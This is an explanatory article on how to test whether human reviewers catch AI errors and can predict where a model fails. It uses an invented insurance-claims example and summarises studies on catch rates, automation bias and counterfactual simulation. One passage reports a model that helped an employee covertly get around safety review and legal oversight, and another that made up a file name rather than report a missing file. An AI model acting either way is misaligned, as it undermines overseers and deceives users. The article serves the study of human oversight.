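# How oversight interfaces are tested: whether people catch AI errors and know where a model fails

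## What a test of human oversight measures

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer watches what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using the system. Researchers have worked on human oversight for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The oversight interface is the screen and controls that the overseer uses to see an output and accept, reject or correct it. Some laws now require an overseer for high-risk systems, but the overseer may still catch few errors, and a test is needed to find out.

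In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims on household policies. For each claim, the screen shows a decision (pay or refuse, and if pay, how much) with a one-sentence reason. A reviewer accepts the decision, rejects it, or types in a corrected one. The AI refuses an £8,000 claim for a burst pipe, giving the reason that the customer reported the damage too late. The customer actually reported it on day 27, within the policy's 30-day limit. Four things have to happen before this customer gets the money.

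### From a visible error to a repaired one

Reviewers can catch an error only if the screen shows the information that reveals it. If the screen gives the AI's reason but not the report date needed to find the mistake, even a careful reviewer can't find it, and a low score reflects the screen more than the reviewer. Omissions can also be difficult to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft medical notes from consultations, points out that a missing fact may be especially hard for clinicians to spot when they check the notes, because they have to recognise what is absent.

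The reviewer then has to notice the error, and even a visible error is easy to miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures, including the errors. Every screen showed the source table with the rules for reading it underneath. People caught 82% of simple errors such as a swapped digit, about 77% of those where the figure belonged to another year or category, and only 31% of those that broke one of the rules. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting a cue from interpreting it. The low rate for rule-breaking errors looks like a failure of interpretation, since people could see the number but apparently did not understand why it was wrong.

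Noticing an error helps only if the reviewer acts on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a tired reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study in which eight people made animated sketches with AI proposals, participants weighed a proposal's flaws against the effort of correcting them and accepted some imperfect proposals. A reviewer who accepts a faulty output may therefore have noticed the fault.

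Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort directly by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type flagged fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed (68% against 66%). The clicks do not show whether those who had to type noticed errors without flagging them or looked less carefully.

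Last, the action has to correct the error. If our reviewer rejects the refusal but then types in a payment of £800, the customer is still owed money. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) shows that people can reject a wrong suggestion and still give a wrong answer. In one experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some deliberately wrong. When a wrong suggestion came with a simple explanation, people adopted it in full 30% of the time, gave a different wrong answer 68% of the time, and gave the right answer 3% of the time.

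A tester who counted every departure from the AI's suggestion as a caught error would report a catch rate of about 70%. That would be too high, because in 64% of cases people picked the ingredient that the AI had wrongly singled out. About half of those who departed from the suggestion had therefore kept its main error and changed something else.

### Counting catches, false alarms and repairs

Suppose the insurer now tests its reviewer on 100 claims (the numbers are invented). The tester has planted an error in 20 of them, meaning a wrong decision for which the tester knows the correct one. The other 80 decisions are right.

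| | AI's decision is wrong (20) | AI's decision is right (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewer accepts | 8 | 72 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The repair rate is the share of all wrong outputs, including those the reviewer accepted, that are replaced with the correct decision. If 9 of the 12 rejected errors are corrected, the repair rate is 9 of 20, or 45%.

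Much of the literature describes the same table in terms of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. In the invented figures, overreliance is 40%, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and underreliance is the same as the false-alarm rate. Beck and colleagues call these two mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection.

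The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before rejecting. False alarms also offset the benefit of catches. The AI alone got 80 of the 100 claims right. If each of the 8 false alarms turns a right decision into a wrong one, 72 of those remain right. Adding the 9 errors the reviewer caught gives the insurer 81 correct decisions, one more than the AI alone, after 100 reviews.

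How often the reviewer agrees with the AI is the simplest statistic and the least informative. Our reviewer accepted 80 of 100 decisions, the same number a perfect reviewer would have accepted. Raees and Papangelis nonetheless found the agreement rate in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, all of which set out to measure appropriate reliance and so reported other measures as well.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied domain experts who labelled passages of text with the help of automated suggestions. The experts accepted over 99% of the fully correct suggestions, a false-alarm rate below 1%. When the system picked out the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the median expert accepted 17% of the labels unchanged, a catch rate of about 83%. One expert accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, so an average over reviewers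 can hide one who catches less than half.

Overreliance is a count of what happened, and one explanation for it is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a commission error by approving the refusal of the burst-pipe claim because the AI recommended it, even though the date is in plain view. A reviewer makes an omission error by not checking a forged invoice because the AI failed to flag it.

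A reviewer may also accept a wrong decision because they don't know the policy, rather than because of bias. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs to know how people do without the AI. *To Trust or to Think* includes this comparison for questions where the AI was wrong. People who worked without the AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, but those who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation did so 8% of the time, a drop too large for ignorance to explain.

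### Where the errors lie

The rates count errors without showing where they fall or what a reviewer would need to know to find them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, supply the missing piece with three functions. Let x be a case, such as one claim. Then

- f(x) is the correct answer for x,
- g(x) is the answer the model gives,
- z(x) is 1 when f(x) differs from g(x), and 0 when they agree.

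The invented claims can be plotted as points on a graph, with the number of days between damage and report on the horizontal axis and the amount claimed on the vertical axis. If all the damage is of a kind the policy covers, only the 30-day limit matters. The task boundary, the line between cases whose correct answers differ, is then a vertical line at day 30, with claims to pay on its left and claims to refuse on its right.

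The AI has learned a slightly different rule. It pays the smallest claims up to day 40, but its cutoff gets earlier as the amount rises, reaching day 20 at £10,000. Its model decision boundary, the line between cases to which it gives different answers, is therefore a slanted line that crosses the vertical one at £5,000. The two lines form two wedges that contain all of the AI's errors. The upper wedge holds large claims that it wrongly refuses, and the lower wedge holds small claims that it wrongly pays. The outline of the wedges is the error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong.

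A £2,000 claim reported on day 10 is to the left of both lines. The AI correctly pays it, so z = 0. The burst pipe claim, for £8,000 on day 27, falls in the upper wedge. The policy requires payment, but the AI's limit for that amount is day 24, so it wrongly rejects the claim and z = 1. A £2,000 claim reported on day 33 falls in the lower wedge. The AI allows claims that small until day 36, so it wrongly pays and z is again 1, but the customer is unlikely to complain about this error.

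Each function is tested with a different question. The question for f is "Should the insurer pay this claim?" The question for g is "What will the AI decide?", and the tester has to hide the AI's decision so the reviewer can't read it off the screen. The question for z is "Is the AI's decision wrong here?" Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure of understanding that was unrelated to all three.

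When there are only two possible answers and the reviewer can see the AI's decision, f and z are equivalent, because if "refuse" is wrong, "pay" is right. This is no longer true for payment amounts. A reviewer may be quite sure that £4,300 is wrong and have no idea what the sum should be, which is one reason why a catch rate can be much higher than a repair rate.

People can also do well on one question and badly on another. A new reviewer who knows the policy well can judge single claims correctly without knowing which claims deserve a second look. An engineer who has never read the policy may predict the AI's decisions but miss its errors. Chen and colleagues illustrate the engineer's problem with an alien who watches a model sort news articles by topic. Highlighted words can teach the alien that "basketball" makes the model answer "sports", but not whether that answer is right, because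 the alien knows no human language. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can improve a person's understanding of how the model behaves (g). Unless the person brings some knowledge of the task, it cannot improve their understanding of the correct answers (f) or the model's errors (z) beyond what the model's answer already offers.

Something similar happens with ordinary people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had participants estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a pricing model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. People who saw a short formula with two inputs were the best at predicting the model's output. Participants were then shown an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Those who could see a formula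 corrected that price less than those who could not. The finding concerns one made-up apartment, but it recurred in a second experiment with 750 new people. It nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the strange layout, so the likely cause is too much to read on the screen.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Good oversight means treating wrong outputs differently from right ones, and planting errors tests whether reviewers do this. Asking reviewers whether they trust the AI or like the screen would be much easier, but a single trust score doesn't measure how they treat right and wrong outputs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on human-factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice.

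People can trust and prefer one interface but catch more AI errors with another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals with an AI's advice and two styles of explanation. One style listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. Most people trusted the ingredient list more (65%) and preferred it (63%). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the similar plates. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles.

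Usability questions have the same problem. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated the statement "I would like to use this system frequently", and those who agreed more strongly tended to do worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Low ratings are not reassuring either, since the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily.

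Attitudes carry some information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, notes that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system, but that intention covers wrong outputs as well as right ones. Beck and colleagues surveyed many of their participants a week before the task and found that attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors, so an insurer should not take its reviewers' enthusiasm for AI as a good sign. Customers' comfort is also an unreliable guide. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people feel better about an AI's decisions when a human is involved, but the evidence that the human improves those decisions is much weaker.

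Ratings are still worth collecting because reviewers who hate an interface will find ways around it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) sensibly records three measures separately: whether participants flag an error in the AI's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict, and whether they say they would trust it again.

### The order of work

A tester at the insurer would first find out whether the reviewers can predict the AI's decisions and say which claims it tends to get wrong. Their answers help the tester choose the test claims and the errors to plant. The tester would then measure how the same people do without the AI or with the old screen, because a catch rate of 60% may be good or bad by comparison. The tester would next settle how to score the results and how many reviewers the test needs, and only then could say whether one design beats another. Testing oversight of an AI agent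 that contacts the customer, orders a survey and issues the payment takes further methods, since the reviewer has to judge a whole record of steps. The last check takes place in daily use, where the correct decisions on real claims aren't known in advance.

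## Testing whether users can predict what the model will do

The tester at the insurer starts with the question for g, which is what the AI will decide on a given claim. Suppose a reviewer believes that the AI treats all late reports alike, when it is stricter with large claims. That reviewer has no particular reason to double-check the refusal of an £8,000 claim. A prediction test can reveal this mistaken belief before the tester plants any errors.

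### The procedure

The tester takes a claim that the AI has already decided and makes a small change that may flip the decision. The reviewer sees the original claim with the AI's decision, then the altered claim without one, and predicts what the AI will do. The tester then runs the AI on the altered claim and compares its decision with the prediction. In the invented example, the tester lowers the burst-pipe claim from £8,000 to £6,000 and leaves the report date at day 27. The AI's cutoff for a £6,000 claim is day 28, so it now pays, and a reviewer who predicted a refusal was wrong.

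Reviewers asked what the AI will do can easily answer what it should do instead. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to guess the answer of a "robot" even when they thought the robot was unreasonable. But an instruction may not be enough. For the £6,000 claim, "pay" is both the AI's decision and the correct one, so a reviewer who answered the wrong question would still get the mark. For a £2,000 claim reported on day 33, the two answers differ, because the policy requires a refusal and the AI pays. The test needs a fair number of claims like that.

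### Other ways of asking

In plain prediction, the reviewer sees a new claim, without an already decided one beside it, and predicts the AI's decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this method in their study of apartment prices. Plain prediction works badly for testing explanations, because an explanation of a decision usually reveals the decision. For example, anyone who reads "the customer reported the damage too late" can tell that the AI refused the claim.

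Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem by having people read the explanation for one input and predict the model's answer to an altered one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the method to free-text explanations written by language models.

Near-identical pairs were first used to test models. Hong and Roth recount that in 2020, Gardner and colleagues asked dataset creators to edit test examples by hand, in small but meaningful ways that usually changed the correct answer. The results are called contrast sets. To use them with people, a tester would run the model on both members of each pair and ask users to predict both answers. If credit requires both predictions to be right, someone who always says "pay" gets no credit, rather than half, on pairs where the AI's answer changes.

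A tester can also let users edit an input and see whether the prediction changes. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird-identification model. Six menus let them recolour or otherwise change parts of the bird, and the screen showed how the prediction and the explanation changed. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. This approach is sensible, but it can miss a rule that depends on two features together. Half of the participants found the edits overwhelming, although six participants used them to correct a misreading of the explanation.

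Edits can be scored for accuracy too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call an edit valid if it flips the model's answer, and measure how far it goes beyond the smallest change needed. Suppose the tester asks a reviewer for the latest report date at which the AI would have paid the £8,000 claim, and the correct answer is day 24. Day 5 is valid but overshoots by 19 days, which suggests that the reviewer has only a vague idea of the cutoff. Day 26 is not valid, since the AI would still refuse the claim.

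Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven language models how an input would have to change to flip their own decisions. When any change was allowed, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they mostly gave one too small to flip the decision. On a task about predicting incomes, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. A tester therefore can't save work by asking the AI where its decision boundary lies. The researchers found the true boundaries by running each model on every combination of two to four features, which took fewer than 2,000 inputs per task. An insurer could do the same with dates and amounts.

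### Complying or refusing, acting or asking

The same method can be used on a language model that answers requests, though its boundary is harder to draw. Suppose the insurer also runs a chat assistant, which refuses a customer's request to rewrite a letter so that the damage appears to have happened a week later. The tester changes the request so that the customer is correcting a mistyped date, and asks the reviewer whether the assistant will now comply. The tester might also check whether the reviewer can predict when the assistant will act and when it will ask first. To do this, the tester could take a payment that the assistant issued without checking, replace the customer's usual bank account with a new one, and ask whether the assistant will still issue the payment without checking.

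Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. One model had helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight, which the system traced to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model made up a file name instead of pointing out that the file was missing, because of an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it flagged the missing file. A reviewer reading the standing instructions could easily miss both lines.

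Language models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a single run is a poor way to check a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and asked predictors whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. The correct answer was yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15. They left out the cases in between. In one example, renaming two parameters in a piece of code reduced the number of responses containing a particular error from 26 to 1. The predictors were AI agents, but a tester could ask people the same question.

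### Scoring predictions with and without an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked people what an explanation implies about other questions, and let them answer that it implies nothing. They defined two scores:

- Simulation precision is the share of altered questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer, counting only the questions where the person could infer one.
- Simulation generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those same questions, so it is high when an explanation applies to varied cases.

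If a person can infer an answer to six of ten altered questions and five of those answers match the model's, precision is 5/6, or 83%. An explanation that people don't eat meat would have higher generality than one that Muslims don't eat pork, because it applies to more kinds of questions.

One of their items shows how a sensible explanation can mislead. Asked if it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no" to that question. On yes/no questions of this kind, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, so an insurer could not use reviewers' approval of the AI's reasons to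 judge whether those reasons help reviewers predict its answers.

Precision does not show how much an explanation helps, because some predictions would have been right without it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues did not test people without the explanation. Later researchers therefore use two phases. People first predict from the original input and the model's answer alone, then predict again with the explanation added. The difference in accuracy between the two phases is the explanation's contribution.

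The invented burst-pipe claim shows how the two phases work. In phase 1, the reviewer sees that the AI refused an £8,000 claim reported on day 27, and has to predict its decision on a £6,000 claim reported on the same day. She knows that day 27 is within the policy's limit, so she assumes the amount was the problem and predicts "pay". In phase 2, she also sees the AI's reason for the refusal, which is that the customer reported the damage too late. The reporting day is the same in both claims, so she switches to "refuse". The AI pays the £6,000. Because the explanation led her to change a correct prediction to a wrong one, this item counts against the explanation.

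A gain of five points means more when people start at 90% than at 50%, because there is less left to gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, meaning the explanation removed a quarter of the wrong predictions on balance. A negative value means the explanation misled people more than it helped them.

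### What happened when people made the predictions

Hong and Roth ran the two-phase test with 28 volunteers, all students, most of whom used language models often. They chose 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, then altered each question in seven ways. Three language models wrote three of the alterations. The other four followed fixed rules: changing a premise, adding background facts, swapping a key word for a related one, or changing a word of degree, such as "all" to "some".

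One original question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered "no". The altered question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match standard pins in size, shape and weight. In phase 2, participants also read GPT-4's explanation that pins have set dimensions and weights, and that Oscars are awards the game would damage. The point about dimensions and weights suggests that GPT-4 will answer "yes" to the altered question, but the point about damage suggests that it will still answer "no".

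Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The table shows accuracy for each kind of alteration and how often the model's answer flipped after that alteration in the researchers' larger question set.

| Alteration | Answer flips | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
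| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Swapped word | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Changed word of degree | 40% | 82% | 84% |

Hong and Roth report in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". This overstates the human results, and later in the paper they call the improvements "modest and uneven". Each row of the table is based on 100 predictions per phase, so the overall gain is about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700. The normalised gain is about 5%. A difference this small could be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample limits what they can detect. Participants also saw the same items twice, always with the explanation second, so some of the gain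 may come from seeing the items again.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy, which is the more worrying result for oversight. A second look may also have raised confidence, but an insurer would not want reviewers who feel much surer of what the AI will do when they are hardly better at predicting it.

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. It helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

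### AI judges in place of people

Human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model make the predictions. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models. Explanations improved predictions by about 30 points for their weaker AI judge (GPT-3.5), about 15 points for their stronger one (GPT-4.1), and two points for people.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In the test of GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on altered questions that GPT-4 wrote, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but the share of questions it answered also rose, from 57% to 91%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. Replacing each declined answer with a coin toss would reduce its expected gain from 33 points to about 16, and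 the stronger judge's from 15 points to about 7.

Even on the same questions, the judge's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Explanations helped people most on questions with added facts, but those were the questions where they helped both judges least when predicting GPT-4. The stronger judge was already right on over 80% of them without an explanation. A tester who used that judge to select the most informative questions would have dropped the kind on which people improved most, though that ranking is uncertain with 100 predictions per kind.

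Chen, Zhong and colleagues got better results with an AI judge. On yes/no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Their annotators had passed an exam and followed a strict rule for deciding whether an explanation implied an answer and, if so, which one, while Hong and Roth's participants could reason however they liked. An AI judge seems a better substitute for a trained annotator applying a rule than for an ordinary user forming an impression.

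The most favourable evidence on explanations comes from tests with AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models using 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, with five language models as predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model tested, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. These results show that the explanations contain usable information about the model, but the small gain Hong and Roth found with people is a reason to doubt that a claims reviewer would extract it. An insurer could reasonably use AI judges to try out a test and discard broken items, but it needs to test its own reviewers to learn what they can predict.

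Averages also hide the explanations that mislead predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

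Some failures to predict a model's answers happen because the model answers inconsistently. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-32B was so inconsistent that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. A tester should estimate this ceiling by running the model repeatedly on the altered cases before blaming reviewers or explanations for the shortfall.

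### How the choice of altered inputs changes the result

The tester can make the same explanation look helpful, useless or harmful by choosing different alterations. In the invented claim, the AI's reason is that the report came too late. If the tester moves the report from day 27 to day 22, the AI pays, and a reviewer who has read the reason can guess that the date mattered. If the tester moves it to day 60, almost everyone predicts a refusal with or without the reason, so the reason doesn't help. If the tester lowers the amount to £6,000, the reason leads the reviewer to the wrong prediction. A test that used only one of these alterations would give a clear result, but that result would hold for only part of the AI's behaviour.

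How often the model's answer changes also affects how to interpret reviewers' scores. In Hong and Roth's question set, someone who always predicted that the model would repeat its first answer would be right about 65% of the time on questions with added facts and 47% of the time on questions with a changed premise. The tester should report this score beside the reviewers' own, since a reviewer can reach it knowing only one of the AI's decisions.

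Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe three faults in earlier tests. Some tests changed only one feature at a time, which can't show how features combine. Others inserted random words or let a language model edit freely, and produced cases that made no sense, such as patients with medically inconsistent details. A third group changed the original input so much that predictors needed to know the model's beliefs about the world. For instance, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people have to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

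Their remedy is to take the altered cases from real data. For each original, they chose other records that differed from it in at most two features and had a mix of correct answers. An insurer could pair each past claim with another that differs only in amount and report date. It should also check that the AI's answer changes in some pairs and stays the same in others.

Planted cues can make explanations look much better than they would on ordinary questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers. In one test, the original question included a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the altered version removed it. Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points on this test and by 2 points on more general altered questions.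 The two tests used different scores, so the gains are not directly comparable, but a tester who relied on planted cues alone could greatly overestimate how much the training helped.

### Does the explanation describe the model or the task?

An explanation can help people predict an AI's answer just by helping them solve the problem. If the AI is usually right, anyone who works out the correct answer will usually predict the AI's answer too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested for this by having an AI judge predict models' answers to questions about passages of text. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's exact-match score by 24 points when it predicted Llama 3's answers, and by about 18 points when it predicted the answers of two other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict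 any competent model's answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping a model's explanation for one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points of normalised gain. A tester at the insurer could adapt this by showing some reviewers a reason that a colleague wrote for the same decision. If they predict the AI as well as reviewers who see the AI's own reasons, then reviewers are learning little about the AI in particular from those reasons.

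The form of the explanation also affected the results in the passage experiment. Some explanations named the parts of the text that had most influenced the answer, a method called feature attribution. Quoting the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, while naming single words had almost no effect. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent prose added only about 2 points. An interface that highlights single words may therefore help reviewers little, though only a test with people could confirm this.

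Tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions or lists of concepts have helped AI agents uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three such tools and tested whether it could predict how an edit would affect unusual behaviours that nobody had planned. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made by reading the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

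### Predicting longer answers

People can't predict the exact wording of a letter or a summary, so tests of longer outputs have to ask about their contents. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small pieces, such as "include the key event" for a news summary. Annotators then checked whether the expected items appeared in the model's output for a new input. On average, 81% to 89% of the items appeared for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical test was also less reliable, because the language model that split up the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time.

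These figures measure how well the model's behaviour fits its explanation. The annotators were checking finished outputs, so their results do not show that people could have predicted the contents in advance. To test that, the insurer could ask reviewers to predict whether a refusal letter will mention the right to appeal before showing it to them. For open-ended outputs, Chen, Zhong and colleagues suggest mixing the model's real output with fakes and asking people to use the explanation to pick out the real one. The fakes have to break the rule stated in the explanation, or even people who understand it perfectly will be unable to tell which output is real.

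## Testing whether users know where the model fails

A reviewer who can predict the AI's decisions may still not know which of them are wrong. In the invented example, she may notice that the AI is stricter with large claims and wrongly assume that the policy is too. The tester therefore needs to test separately whether she knows z, the function that marks the AI's errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to where the AI fails, because an AI that matches or beats people on average can still have what Kelly et al. (2023) call "blindspots".

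### Predicting, naming and choosing

In the most direct test, the reviewer sees a claim but not the AI's decision, and predicts whether the AI will get it right. The decision has to stay hidden because she could otherwise check it against the policy. Her score also needs a baseline, since someone who always answers "it will be right" scores 80% with an AI that is right on 80 claims out of 100. Some reviewers may assume that the AI struggles with whatever they find difficult. To check for this, the tester can include claims that people find hard but the AI gets right.

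Alternatively, the tester can ask the reviewer which kinds of claim the AI gets wrong. In the invented example, a good answer would be "it refuses big claims that came in just before the deadline". This description covers far more claims than a test could include, but someone has to decide whether it is accurate enough. "It's bad at big claims" is too broad, since the AI correctly pays big claims reported in the first two weeks. The results can also mislead, because some people recognise likely errors without being able to describe the pattern, while others describe it correctly but ignore it when they work.

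Letting the reviewer choose which claims to hand to the AI comes closest to real work, but her choice depends on more than her knowledge of the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for mixing up judging how likely the AI is to be right with making the best decision given that judgement. A reviewer who hands over the burst-pipe claim may wrongly think the AI is reliable on such claims, or she may know that it isn't but trust herself even less.

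The tester can separate these explanations by asking reviewers, before each choice, how likely the AI is to be right and how confident they are in their own answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment on both, with 240 people and a simulated AI. Choices depended mainly on how accurate people believed the AI to be. Among people with the same belief about the AI, the more confident ones tended to rely on it less.

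### Learning the error boundary by trial and error

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the error boundary as the function z with the labels reversed, so it returns "true" where the AI is right. The user's mental model is another function, which returns "true" where the user trusts the AI. It can only use the features the user sees. If the insurer's AI uses a field that isn't on the reviewer's screen, some of its errors will look random to her however carefully she watches.

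Bansal and colleagues built a game to test how people learn an error boundary. Workers on a crowdsourcing site checked objects on an assembly line for defects, and an AI called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not rely on knowledge of the task and had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

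In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One worker learned from costly mistakes to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. She then learned to override those too, made a mistake on another red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. Workers saw the outcome after every object, whereas a claims reviewer would rarely learn it so quickly.

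Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors fell in one group, such as red squares, than when they fell in two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns.

The researchers also varied how reliably the pattern held. When Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects in the error group and never wrong elsewhere, workers still improved over time. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

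The payments may explain part of that last result. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting his advice pays on average only when

4p > 16(1 − p), which means p > 80%.

Outside the error group, Marvin's advice was right 85% of the time, so accepting it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the versions where it was never wrong there. With an average gain of only 1 cent, even a worker who understood the pattern perfectly gave up very little by pressing "compute" every time. Some workers may have learned the boundary and decided that the gain wasn't worth the risk, and a test based on choices alone cannot identify them.

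The experiment probably also overstates how well people learn. To remove spam, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which may have removed honest workers who never found the pattern. Each condition also had only 25 workers. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so there is not much other evidence to compare with these results.

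### Catching errors without knowing the pattern

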